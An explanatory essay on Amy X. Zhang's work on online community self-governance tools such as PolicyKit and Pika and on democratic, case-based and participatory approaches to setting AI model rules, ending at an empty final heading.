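# Amy X. Zhang's views on community and democratic governance of AI

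## Zhang's case for letting online communities govern themselves

Amy X. Zhang is a computer scientist at the University of Washington, where she heads the Social Futures Lab, which designs software for online communities. She joined the university in 2020 and became an associate professor with tenure in August 2025. Most of her work concerns discussion groups and social media. Since 2023 she has also co-written papers on AI alignment, which means making an AI system behave as the people it serves or affects would want. In 2021 and 2022 she sat on the academic advisory board of Birdwatch, a Twitter program that lets ordinary users weigh in on questionable posts and is now called Community Notes on X. A February 2025 profile by the university's Allen School of computer science says she plans to study how offline institutions might help people rethink how AI is governed. Her ideas about AI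 grew out of an older argument about online communities.

### The inherited pattern

When somebody creates a group on Reddit, Slack or Discord, the software usually makes that person its administrator. The administrator appoints moderators, who can delete posts and remove members. Everybody else can post, complain or leave. This is top-down governance, in which a company or a few administrators set the rules and ordinary users have no formal say. Under platform self-governance, the members of an online community make, change and enforce their own rules. Zhang criticizes community software for having top-down governance built in and leaving members to run any other system by hand.

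Zhang makes the case in two interviews. She recorded the earlier one with Ethan Zuckerman, host of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, at the end of her first quarter in Washington. The episode, *Amy Zhang is Building Open Sources Tools for Healthy Online Communities*, was released on January 13, 2021. Josh Kramer conducted the later one for *Democratizing power in online communities*, an issue of the New_ Public newsletter. That issue is undated but most likely from late 2023, because Zhang describes a new tool as just finished and the paper on that tool came out in October 2023. Another New_ Public issue, *The internet was supposed to be democratic. Why isn't it?*, from about March 2024, also mentions a recent conversation with her.

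Zhang (2020), in *PolicyKit*, the abstract of a talk that April, compared the usual arrangement to permissions in UNIX, an operating system on which an administrator decides who may read or change each file. According to *Pika* (Wang, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), a paper Zhang co-wrote, bulletin boards, Usenet groups and mailing lists ran on a server that somebody had to operate, and the operator controlled access. Commercial platforms later took over the servers and kept the arrangement, though it was no longer technically necessary. The media theorist Nathan Schneider, whose book *Governable Spaces* was excerpted by New_ Public, attributes its survival to the fact that platforms do not pay volunteer moderators, who get unchecked power as compensation. If Schneider is right, companies and some moderators both have a reason to keep the arrangement.

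Zhang thinks the pattern is bad even for the people it puts in charge. She told Kramer that a few volunteers end up fighting spam, mediating conflicts and coping with problems the platform itself causes, which leads to high turnover and sometimes poor leadership. In the podcast she also mentioned burnout, splits within communities and crises of legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of a decision as properly made even when they dislike the result. Nobody trains these volunteers. Someone signs up to moderate a Facebook group, it grows to a hundred thousand members, and the moderator has to learn to govern by trial and error. The members, who might share the work, have no say in the rules or who enforces them.

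Zhang presents this as her reading of other people's research, which is mixed. Schneider cites a survey of Reddit users in which top-down governance brought moderators some psychological benefits, particularly in large communities, while more democratic models brought different ones. A moderator in sole charge may therefore not want to share the job, even when tired.

Her other argument is based on the variety of online communities. Millions of communities of different sizes and purposes use the same pattern, and the platform above them applies one guideline, and often one algorithm, to everybody. Zhang told Reimagining the Internet that no single guideline or definition of harassment can serve millions or billions of people. She had just given a guest lecture to first- and second-year students whose assignment was to build a toxicity classifier, a program that labels comments as toxic or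 acceptable. She asked them what happens when a platform applies one such program to millions of people with different cultural norms. The program also still depends on human judgment, because contract workers have to keep labeling comments to train it.

Some of her evidence comes from Squadbox, a tool for people harassed by email that she, Kaitlin Mahar and David Karger presented in 2018. Before building it, the team interviewed teachers, scientists, activists and people with hostile former partners, among others, and found that they had very different ideas of what harassment was and how to deal with it. Their most common remedy was to give a friend their password or forward the messages, so that the friend could delete, report or answer them. Squadbox builds on this practice by letting trusted friends screen the mail according to the recipient's instructions.

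This evidence of disagreement among individuals supports giving each person control, which is slightly different from community self-governance. A majority vote inside a community can override a dissenting member just as a company guideline can. Zhang has worked on tools for individuals as well as communities. One is FilterBuddy, which, according to the Allen School, lets content creators build their own comment filters. She has also surveyed users on whether they want that kind of control.

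### How PolicyKit carries out a decision

Offline institutions have tried many alternatives to rule by administrators, such as elections, juries, elected representatives and term limits. Several of these involve a democratic process, which is a way of deciding together in which participants are equals at an essential stage. In a vote, each member's ballot counts the same, and in a random jury, each member has the same chance of selection. A Slack group could agree to use either, but someone would have to count the votes or follow up with the jurors, and then ask the administrator to act on the result.

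PolicyKit, which Zhang published in 2020 with Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein, automates that work. The open-source software connects to a platform the community already uses, so nobody has to move elsewhere. It separates an action, which a member proposes, from the procedure that determines whether the action goes ahead. Slack ordinarily combines the two, so anyone with permission to rename a channel can simply rename it. With PolicyKit, a community can keep that action and replace the procedure for approving it.

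Suppose a Slack group decides that a random jury should replace an administrator in approving new names for channels. Someone first connects PolicyKit to the group through Slack's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software observe events and carry out operations on the platform. A member then writes the policy, which in the original version of PolicyKit is a short Python script. The script specifies which action it covers, how to choose jurors, and how many votes count as approval, such as two votes from a jury of three.

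In Wang and colleagues' example, Bob then tries to rename the channel #general. Slack sends the event to PolicyKit, which finds the group policy that applies. PolicyKit picks three members at random, requests their votes and keeps the vote open so they can reply in their own time. If two approve, PolicyKit renames the channel; otherwise, the name stays the same. A vote of the whole group only requires changing the script to poll every eligible member and apply a different threshold. All of this happens inside Slack, and Zhang told Kramer that members who don't write policies never have to open PolicyKit.

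The same system can run rotating elections for moderators, or a digital jury, a small panel of users who decide a content moderation case together. It can also govern changes to the rules themselves, and one of Kramer's examples is a random jury for changing policies. The PolicyKit documentation includes a vote on expenses through Open Collective, a service that groups use to handle shared money. Zhang said that co-ops and mutual-aid groups had wanted a more transparent way to pay out funds, and that a few communities were using this connection.

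PolicyKit can govern only what a platform's API allows. Zhang described the Slack connection as fully featured and those for Reddit and Discord as still needing a lot of work. If a company restricts its API, its users lose some of their ability to govern themselves, whatever they have voted for. PolicyKit had also seen little use and was still in private testing in late 2023, three years after its first version. It had therefore shown that software can carry out a jury's decision, but not yet that communities with juries fare better.

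Zhang and her collaborators saw the tool as part of a larger governance system. At *Governance Layers*, a workshop held in June 2020, Schneider and Zhang (2020) presented it alongside CommunityRule, a web application that informal groups use to write basic governance documents. The workshop's premise was that users might create many governance processes and connect them into networks. In 2021 the two worked with Primavera De Filippi, Seth Frey and Joshua Tan to publish *Modular Politics*, whose subtitle proposes "a governance layer for online communities".

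### Pika and the problem of code

Writing a community's rules in Python may only transfer power from its administrator to a technical elite, since members who cannot program can neither write the rules nor check them. Wang and colleagues themselves raise this objection to PolicyKit. In the system's first years, communities told Zhang's team what they wanted and the team wrote the script.

Pika replaces the script with a web form. The user picks an action, such as renaming a Slack channel, and narrows it with filters, so that the policy applies, for instance, only to #general and only to members without special powers. The user then chooses a basic procedure, such as consensus voting, a jury, ranked voting or a "benevolent dictator", and adjusts settings like the number of jurors. The user can also add reminders for people who have not voted or an announcement of the outcome. Pika has prewritten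 code for each choice and combines it into a Python program that PolicyKit can run.

Wang and colleagues tested Pika with ten people who had experience of community governance but did not program, and with seven programmers for comparison. The first task was to require a consensus vote before anyone could invite a new user to a private channel. The second was to set up a ranked election of administrators that begins when a member posts a command listing the candidates. Nine of the ten non-programmers completed the first task, in 7.5 minutes on average. Nine attempted the election and seven succeeded, in 8.6 minutes. Programmers took 19.9 and 21.6 minutes to write the same two policies as PolicyKit code, compared with 3.6 and 4.4 minutes using Pika.

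The averages leave out people who failed, which slightly favors Pika. Other parts of the test favored code, because the programmers had encountered the concepts in Pika before they began to write, could copy from a worked example, and did not have to debug. The non-programmers were less positive than the timings suggest, giving the statement that the system was easy to use 2.8 out of 5. Four of the ten spent half their time wording the messages that members would receive, a part of governing that has little to do with programming.

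The participants also proposed more than 25 policies of their own, and Pika's form could describe most of them. It could not handle rules that depend on a continuing condition rather than an event, such as holding an election once an administrator has been inactive for a month. Programmers still have to write any component the library lacks. The study measured how fast people can write rules, and no community used the rules they wrote.

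### Governing at several levels

A community that governs itself still operates on a platform that someone else runs. In 2023, Zhang and two colleagues examined how communities and platforms divide power, drawing on theories of federalism, in which a central government shares authority with its states, and of polycentric governance, in which several centers of power have overlapping responsibilities. On a social platform, the top level is the company or foundation, the middle level is the groups, channels or servers that have their own rules, and the bottom level is individual users. Reddit and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, both leave most daily decisions to the middle level, but Reddit can ban an entire community, while Mastodon has no central authority that can.

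A community governs itself only if the people who receive authority from the platform answer to its members. Otherwise, the transfer replaces one large autocracy with many small ones. Reddit's moderators can be largely independent of both the company and their own members, whose main recourse is to leave. On Wikipedia, by contrast, the community can strip an administrator of special powers.

Platforms still have work to do when communities govern themselves. Separate communities often build the same tools, and a platform can spread the ones that work. Reddit did this with Automod, a moderation program that many of its communities had adopted by choice before the company made it standard. A platform can also supply money, staff or training, and it is better placed to act against harassment that crosses between communities. It also has to hold badly run communities to account, which platforms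 rarely do unless there is a public scandal. Zhang and her colleagues accept that spreading power around adds overhead and creates more places where things can go wrong.

### Which procedure, and whose work

These tools leave the choice of procedure to the community, and Zhang does not claim to know which one it should adopt. "There aren't pat answers that we can just hand down to communities," she told Kramer. The right procedure probably depends on how large a group is and whether it has a few very active members and many silent ones. She expects communities to experiment, revise and copy from each other, and perhaps to receive recommendations once more of them have tried the software. A group could therefore choose the benevolent dictator from Pika's menu, so Zhang objects to top-down governance more because hardly anybody chose it than because it is always wrong.

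Zhang is warier about the work this gives users, because a company that hands over its decisions to them may simply be getting free labor. On Reimagining the Internet, she said that giving users more to do must be "an act of empowerment" and not a transfer of responsibility or labor. Tools should therefore support users in this work and let them help each other with it, as Squadbox does.

The line is harder to draw in practice than she makes it sound, because an hour of jury duty saves a platform money whether or not the juror feels empowered. The difference is presumably whether the juror's decision binds anyone. Zhang was not hopeful about the large companies on that point. She said they had improved their tools for moderators but were often afraid of relinquishing power to users, which suggests that they hand over the work of moderation but keep the authority.

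## From platforms to AI: why general rules are not enough, and how judged cases could help

The companies that make chatbots have the same kind of authority over them that platforms have over discussion groups. Zhang drew this comparison in the abstract of a 2024 talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. She wrote that decisions about widely used technologies, including social media and generative AI, are often made from the top down, although their users have different preferences and norms. She asked who gets to set the rules, by what procedure, and whether everyone must follow the same ones. She had made the same complaint with her earlier example of one toxicity classifier for millions of people. A chatbot likewise applies one standard to everybody when it answers or refuses a question.

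For AI, Zhang said she wanted "decision-making workflows for large-scale democratic alignment that are legitimate and consistent". Consistency had mattered less in her work on communities. If two juries in a Slack group treat similar requests differently, the members can argue about it. People who ask a chatbot similar questions are strangers, and few will learn that others got different answers.

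### What a general rule leaves open

An LLM policy is a written statement of how a large language model, an AI system that produces text, should respond. Zhang's lab criticizes typical policies, such as "be as harmless as possible", on an undated University of Washington project page. The lab asks what "harmless" means for a chatbot in online therapy. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a client's self-harm avoids saying anything dangerous but may leave the client without help. A rule against illegal content has a similar problem, because the same answer can be legal for one user and illegal for another.

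Such rules belong to the constitutional approach, which guides an AI system with a list of general written principles. In the version that the AI company Anthropic developed, a model compares possible answers against the principles, and the company uses those comparisons to train it. The weakness of this approach, as the legal researcher Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, is that a model told to be just will apply whatever meaning of "just" it absorbed from its training data, and nobody can easily predict how it will apply that meaning in a new situation.

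Caputo also reports evidence in favor of general rules. Anthropic's researchers once replaced the detailed list with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human ratings, though detailed principles gave more control over particular behavior. A vague rule can therefore work quite well. The lab's objection is strongest when people accept the same rule but disagree about what it requires.

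### Building a case repository

The lab proposes a case repository, a collection of concrete situations with judgments on how an AI system should respond to each. The idea comes from common law, in which courts decide new disputes partly by comparing them with old ones. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build such a repository, using legal advice as its example. Zhang is one of the paper's five authors. A grant program at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supported the work.

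They began with 33 "seed" cases, many of them from a Reddit community where people ask for legal advice. In one, someone let a man stay in their apartment as a favor, and he has hit them and refuses to leave. In another, the owner of a free mobile game asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The game has millions of American users, and the company shows ads and sells user data.

The team showed legal experts these cases and five kinds of reply a chatbot might give. The chatbot could warn that the question breaks its content policy, refuse and recommend a professional, offer general advice, give a specific answer that cites particular laws, or ask a follow-up question. The experts said which replies they would be comfortable letting the person read, and which facts their choice depended on. For the game company, those facts included where it operates, whether minors play, what data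 it collects, what is in its terms of service, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then wrote variations on the case by changing one of those facts. When asked to vary the advertisers' behavior, it wrote one version in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data and keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. The rest of the story stayed almost the same, so if people approve of different replies to the three versions, the advertisers' behavior is presumably the reason. The lab warns that some combinations of case and fact produce confusing stories.

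In the next stage, members of the public each see a case with the five replies, and rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate each reply is, how likely it is to harm the rater, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also correct badly written cases. For a public chatbot, the lab wants a representative sample of the population to make these judgments, and for a private one, the community that uses it. The lab does not expect everyone to agree, but hopes the process will give the judgments legitimacy, as voting does for an election result.

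A judged case can then serve as a precedent for new, similar cases. Suppose the owner of a puzzle app asks about selling players' data. The system would look up the game-company cases, and if people had preferred a reply that started by asking whether children play, the model would start with that question too. In 2023 this last step was only a plan. The lab's project page describes the public judgments as a pilot study with results to come, and Caputo wrote in 2024 that the approach had not yet been used to train or align a language model. Zhang and her co-authors have since tested parts of the idea on other material.

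### What the lawyers recommended

*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the expert workshops. Twenty legal experts, most of them practicing attorneys in the United States, took part in August 2023. Each expert chose two to four cases, worked on them alone for 10 to 15 minutes and then discussed them with the group for about half an hour. Feng and colleagues count six workshops and five kinds of reply, while Cheong and colleagues count seven of each.

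The discussions produced 25 considerations, which Cheong and colleagues sort into a four-part framework:

- **The user:** where they live, how much law they know and what help they can afford.
- **The question:** which facts are missing, which laws apply and what is at stake.
- **The AI system:** how accurate it is and whether it can keep a confidence.
- **The effects:** what the answer might do to the user and to other people.

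Some of these would be hard to derive from a rule about harmlessness. For example, a client's conversation with a lawyer is generally privileged, but a conversation with a chatbot generally is not, so an opponent or prosecutor could obtain whatever the user has admitted. The experts' most promising suggestion was that a chatbot should ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting, to help users work out what they need to know. But asking more questions also produces more potential evidence.

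Most of the experts wanted chatbots to give legal information but not legal opinions. None chose the content warning, and few chose a reply that recommended what to do. Experts who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personal answers, while some opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions. Cheong and colleagues report limited consensus on how a model should respond.

"Give information, not opinions" is another general rule that people understand mainly through cases. According to the experts, a chatbot may say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington, but not that a user who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking might be guilty of it. American courts have also struggled with this distinction, and one found that a booklet about trusts and taxes went beyond information into opinion.

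The workshops were better suited to finding considerations than to setting precedents. Twenty people each reviewed two to four cases, which gives at most 80 reviews, or fewer than three per case. Cheong and colleagues think the cases drew out more detailed insights than a discussion of principles would have, but they had no comparison group to test this. On its project page, the lab treats it as an open question whether cases help people agree faster or make them lose sight of the bigger picture.

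### Testing precedents against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared cases and rules directly, although for moderating comments and rating toxicity, not writing chatbot answers. Thirty-five people from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from a website for paid research participants rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from written guidelines. Others saw 15 past decisions on similar items, which software had found by comparing the texts' meanings.

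Participants in the precedent condition marked which past decisions applied to the new item, and the system adopted the most common outcome among those decisions. Chen and Zhang also had GPT-4 do the task, once with precedents and once with guidelines. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of guidelines.

| Group | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
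| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These large gains depended on making the precedents binding. When participants gave their own verdicts after reading the past decisions, they were not significantly more accurate than with guidelines in four of the five groups. People were apparently better at recognizing a relevant case than at deciding what to do about it. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people judge each other's behavior in personal conflicts. There, participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines, and binding precedents made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's lenient moderation contributed to this result.

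The toxicity results probably overstate the benefit of precedents. Both groups of raters worked from the same general guidelines, while the precedents contained each group's own past ratings, so some of the gain may come simply from having information about the group. The Reddit comparison is fairer because each community had its own guidelines, but the r/Coronavirus figure for people comes from a single batch of ten comments.

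"Accuracy" on Reddit also meant agreement with the moderators' actual decisions. If community members have no say in moderation, a system built on past decisions will reproduce top-down governance more faithfully than written rules do. Following precedent makes decisions consistent, but whether it also makes them democratic depends on who set the precedents.

### Finding the cases that matter to a group

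*Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang also co-authored, applies a related method to chatbot answers. Its aim is pluralistic alignment, which takes account of groups with different values instead of assuming one shared set. When a question arrives, the method adds examples of a group's preferences to the model's instructions, without retraining the model.

Existing systems usually pick the examples that most resemble the new question. Chen and colleagues argue that resemblance is not enough, because two groups can both value accuracy and politeness and still disagree about which matters more. Spica therefore also uses group members' ratings of several possible replies to each example. It scores each example on stability, which is high when members agree about a reply, and contrast, which is high when each member rates some replies much better than others. If everyone gives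 a refusal 1 out of 5 and a detailed answer 5, the example scores high on both. If everyone gives every reply a 3, stability is high but contrast is low, and the example gives the model almost no guidance.

Spica combines the measures in a weighted sum:

*score = w₁ × distance + w₂ × stability + w₃ × contrast + constant*

Distance is how far the example is from the new question in meaning. Stability is the negative of the variance between members' ratings of the same reply, and contrast is the variance between one member's ratings of different replies. Both are averaged over the example. Chen and colleagues fit the weights so that the score predicts how much the example's ratings would differ from the group's ratings for the new question. The system then picks the examples with the lowest scores.

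To test this, they divided American participants into four groups by political party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. In the main round, 544 people rated replies to questions that others had asked language models, mostly on controversial subjects. Another 120 people rated the finished answers. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best version of Spica scored 0.072 points higher on a five-point scale than the model without examples. No method was significantly better across all the groups together. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the gain was close to zero.

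When the system chose examples by resemblance alone, both Democratic groups preferred the adjusted answers to GPT-4o's original ones, while both Republican groups preferred the originals. With Spica, all four groups preferred the adjusted answers, by 0.05 to 0.10 points. Only non-religious Republicans rated Spica's answers significantly higher than those based on resemblance, by 0.16 points. That result only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.044), and with four groups tested, it could easily be chance.

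The group norms were also based on little data. Chen and colleagues guaranteed only two raters per group for each example, so a "stable" norm could mean that two people happened to agree. They chose party and religion partly because participants from those groups were easy to recruit, and they do not recommend aligning AI along those lines. They warn that models fitted to separate groups could become echo chambers and divide society further.

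### Who picks the cases, and what happens when they conflict

Moving from rules to cases also gives some power to whoever selects the cases. Researchers chose the legal questions, and lawyers decided which facts to vary. Caputo objects to the lawyers' role because a fact that matters only to other people never gets tested. There is some evidence for this concern. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with cultural values, reports that communities differ in which situations they think reveal their values. A group that judges cases chosen by others may therefore never get to the questions it cares about most.

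The choice of replies also matters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that discusses Spica, points out that people cannot choose a viewpoint that is missing from the options. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing new replies instead of relying on what existing models produce, but they still sorted the replies into five types that they had defined themselves.

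Even a well-chosen collection of cases does not settle which precedent applies. Caputo takes this objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways. The three versions of the mobile-game case, for example, have nearly identical wording but may call for different replies. Software that compares texts would probably find all three. Chen and Zhang deal with this by having a person or a model check whether each case applies, but to save work they do not ask for reasons. That makes it harder to find out later why a system applied one case and not another.

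When the chosen precedents conflict, Chen and Zhang follow the majority and break ties in favor of the case closest to the new one. In a court, the conflict would prompt further argument. Counting is quicker, but it gives old decisions as much weight as recent ones, so a community's older decisions could prevail even after it has changed its mind. Leaving the conflict to the model may not work either. According to *PICACO*, a 2026 paper on this kind of alignment, language models have trouble reconciling several values in a single set of instructions and may follow only some of them.

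These problems are a good reason to keep written principles too, and the lab wants case repositories to "supplement, not replace" the constitutional approach. Caputo credits the Washington team with claiming that cases are "a better foundation" for alignment than principles or human ratings, which goes further than the team's own description. He wrote the article in 2024 and has since worked with the team. He favors a combination himself, in which members of the public would choose principles, a model would write cases that test them, and people would judge the results. If people who chose different principles still agreed about a case, the model could follow that judgment without anyone having to settle which principle was right.

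## Who takes part in setting AI rules, and how much power they hold

When a company says the public helped write its AI rules, it is still unclear who drafted them and whether the company had to follow them. Zhang has co-written papers on both questions. Several discuss Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which members of the public helped write the principles for training a model.

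### A constitution from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

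The researchers then had to turn this material into a constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

*score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)*

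If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.45. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.72. They also merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

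Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two models scored almost the same in language and math. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, so their results are better evidence that public input did not harm the model than that the public got the behavior it asked for.

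Caputo thinks the experiment points toward more democratic alignment, but calls the process a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula does protect minorities somewhat, because a statement fails if either group mostly rejects it. But it protects only the groups the software finds, so a minority spread across both could still lose every vote.

### Trying out a rule while writing it

The public in this experiment could not try a model that followed their rules and then revise the rules. Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, call this a "participatory ceiling". People give their input early and may not see its effect until the company has trained, tested and released the model. Zhang is one of the four authors, who make the same criticism of the case repositories they had proposed a year earlier.

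Their alternative is policy prototyping, in which a group writes a rule, immediately tries it on a model and revises it. The idea comes from product design, where designers test rough versions before building anything expensive. Governments find this difficult because a law can take years to show its effects, but adding a rule to a language model's instructions can change its behavior in seconds.

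The proposal grew out of 15 weeks of observation at an AI company, which *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) later identified as OpenAI. Between January and April 2024, nine mental health experts met online for 19 workshops on how a chatbot should respond to questions about mental health. They sorted sample questions into categories, and drafted and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet.

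The experts had no model that followed their rules, so they could not see what the rules did. For example, they never learned whether their rule against minimizing a user's feelings worked. Therapists sometimes minimize feelings to good effect, but one expert thought it would be hard for a model to judge when to do so. Another expert warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

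The experts also spent a lot of time on exact wording, which several of them thought was a poor use of their expertise. Working through concrete questions from users was more productive. When they discussed someone who had mentioned dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. Another suggested that the model ask how much the person could pay for therapy, so that it could recommend a suitable service.

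Feng and colleagues concluded that groups should work together in real time, discuss concrete scenarios, test their rules immediately and polish them later. The scenarios resemble the cases in a case repository, but people use them to help write general rules rather than as precedents.

### How PolicyPad works and how well it did

The team designed PolicyPad, software for policy prototyping, with the experts from the OpenAI workshops. It resembles a shared online document with a chatbot in a sidebar. The document contains the policy, and the sidebar contains sample conversations between users and a chatbot.

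Suppose some lawyers read a conversation in which the chatbot gives legal advice without asking where the user lives. One of them adds a rule that the model must ask for the user's jurisdiction first, then clicks a button to regenerate the reply. PolicyPad includes the policy in the instructions for Llama 3.3, a freely available model from Meta, so the lawyer can see immediately whether the new reply includes the question. The lawyer can also continue the conversation as the user to look for cases where the rule fails.

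Members run these tests privately, but any of them can bring a conversation into the document for the group to discuss. If the group edits the chatbot's reply, a second AI model suggests a rule that would produce replies more like the edited one. When the group saves the policy, PolicyPad generates new replies to all the sample conversations. It also checks the policy against a list of standards, such as clear wording, that the group can change.

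Twenty-two professionals, ten from mental health and twelve from law, tested PolicyPad in groups of two to four. Each group had 25 minutes to write rules with PolicyPad about either the chatbot's tone or its hard limits, and 25 minutes to write the other set with a simpler tool. The simpler tool had the same editor and model but no built-in scenarios or list of standards. Half of the groups used it first.

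The team then counted how many of the rules were new compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules and the recommendations from the earlier legal-advice workshops. An AI model picked out likely candidates, and two researchers made the final decision. With PolicyPad, 40 rules were new (51.9%), compared with 10 (18.2%) with the simpler tool. For example, one group of lawyers wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. A mental health group wanted it to give crisis hotlines with little surrounding text.

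PolicyPad had some advantages in this comparison. The groups accepted every rule that its second model suggested, so some of the new ideas may have come from the AI. People using the simpler tool got the sample questions in a separate document, and only if they asked. Five of the ten mental health experts had also been in the workshops where the team developed PolicyPad. The novelty judgments were also uncertain, since the two researchers agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences (Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

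New rules are not necessarily better, either. Experts who rated policies by other groups in their field typically gave policies from both tools 4 out of 5, on covering important considerations and on how much the experts agreed with them. Nobody tested whether the rules led to better answers for users.

Domain experts wrote the rules, and the study included no clients or other members of the public, which could affect the rules. Referring more people to lawyers may protect them from bad advice, but it also protects lawyers' business, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer might prefer a different rule. Feng and colleagues see experts' ability to influence how AI affects their own work as a benefit. They also want to involve the wider public, perhaps through many small groups whose results feed into a regional or national assembly.

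PolicyPad gives its users no power over the company that runs the chatbot. In the mental health workshops, OpenAI or its collaborators set the agenda. Feng and colleagues assume that developers will be open to at least some policy suggestions from outside their company.

### Levels of democratic power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) proposes a scale, called the Democracy Levels, for how much power participants have. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation led the work, and Zhang is one of the 14 authors. The framework starts with a unilateral authority, meaning a body, such as an AI company, that can make decisions within its domain without a meaningful check. The levels measure how much of that authority's power has moved to a democratic process. The table applies them to a company's rules on using AI to persuade people.

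| Level | What happens to the rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone. |
| 1 | A democratic process produces recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them. |
| 2 | The process produces finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under criteria or a procedure it set beforehand. |
| 3 | The finished rules are binding. The company cannot veto them, though a procedure set beforehand can find them infeasible. |
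| 4 | A binding process also starts automatically under agreed conditions, such as the planned release of a new model. |
| 5 | Democratic bodies that check each other also decide when and how to revise the rules. |

Level 4 matters because a company at level 3 still chooses when to consult anyone. It could accept binding decisions on minor questions and never ask the questions whose answers it fears. A company can also be at different levels for different decisions, such as level 2 for releasing models and level 4 for the document describing how they should behave.

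Ovadya and colleagues say Collective Constitutional AI arguably moved from level 0 to level 1. The public's principles informed a research model, and Anthropic later used one of those principles to train a model it released. The same process could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and reject the public's statements. A binding promise to adopt the result could have brought it to level 3. Neither change would have required different participants or another vote.

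Public input at OpenAI looks similar. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about the Model Spec, the company's LLM policy. Most of their views matched it, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. Unless the company had committed beforehand to making those changes, this was also level 1. In March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as one of the "public feedback mechanisms" it was investing in, which suggests advice more than binding decisions.

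Ovadya and colleagues do not rate the legal-advice workshops, but their definitions seem to put the project at level 1 at most, because it produced recommendations that no company had promised to follow. Even level 1 may be too high, because the framework is about democratic processes, and the researchers chose the lawyers for their expertise. The lawyers did not represent the people who ask chatbots for legal help. The public ratings planned for the next stage would have been closer to a democratic process.

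### When to hand over power

Ovadya and colleagues support democratic control with traditional arguments that democracy can make the use of power legitimate, that it treats people as moral equals and helps prevent some from dominating others, and that a large group may know things a few decision-makers do not. They think the moral case is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot reasonably avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the process. Their examples of such decisions include how safe a model must be before release, limits on relationships between people and AI, and major changes to a model that many people depend on emotionally.

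They also appeal to companies' self-interest, arguing that sharing power over a few critical decisions burdens a company much less than reacting to new regulation, an antitrust case or a loss of public trust. Sharing power may also help the company settle a controversy when its stakeholders disagree. But this argument may not move a company very far up the scale, because a company that can win public trust with a level 1 survey has little reason to give up its veto.

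A higher level is not always better, because the process may not be good enough for the power it receives. The framework therefore includes conditions for process quality, delegation and trust. Process quality depends on whether the participants represent the people concerned, have enough information and time to deliberate, and reach a decision that someone can carry out. The process should also resist manipulation and be understandable to outsiders. Delegation depends on whether the authority has made the process part of its operations, committed itself to the results, and found technical or legal means to bind itself. Trust depends on whether the public knows about the process, is willing to take part and accepts its legitimacy, and whether outside watchdogs can hold the authority to its promises.

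A process can have a lot of power without fully meeting these conditions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4, but its design does not make it representative of the public. By contrast, they describe a hypothetical British citizens' assembly in which 100 people, chosen by lot to match the population, spend 60 hours learning about AI persuasion and deliberating. The government promises to respond publicly but does not have to follow the recommendations, and few people outside the assembly know much about it.

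If participants in a level 3 process are badly informed, or an organized group has manipulated it, the company is stuck with a bad decision. The backlash could also reduce trust in later attempts. Even a good process may be too slow for an emergency or unnecessary for a private technical matter, and levels 4 and 5 need funding every year. A company can limit the risk by agreeing to be bound only for a fixed period, such as two years.

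### Control by one user

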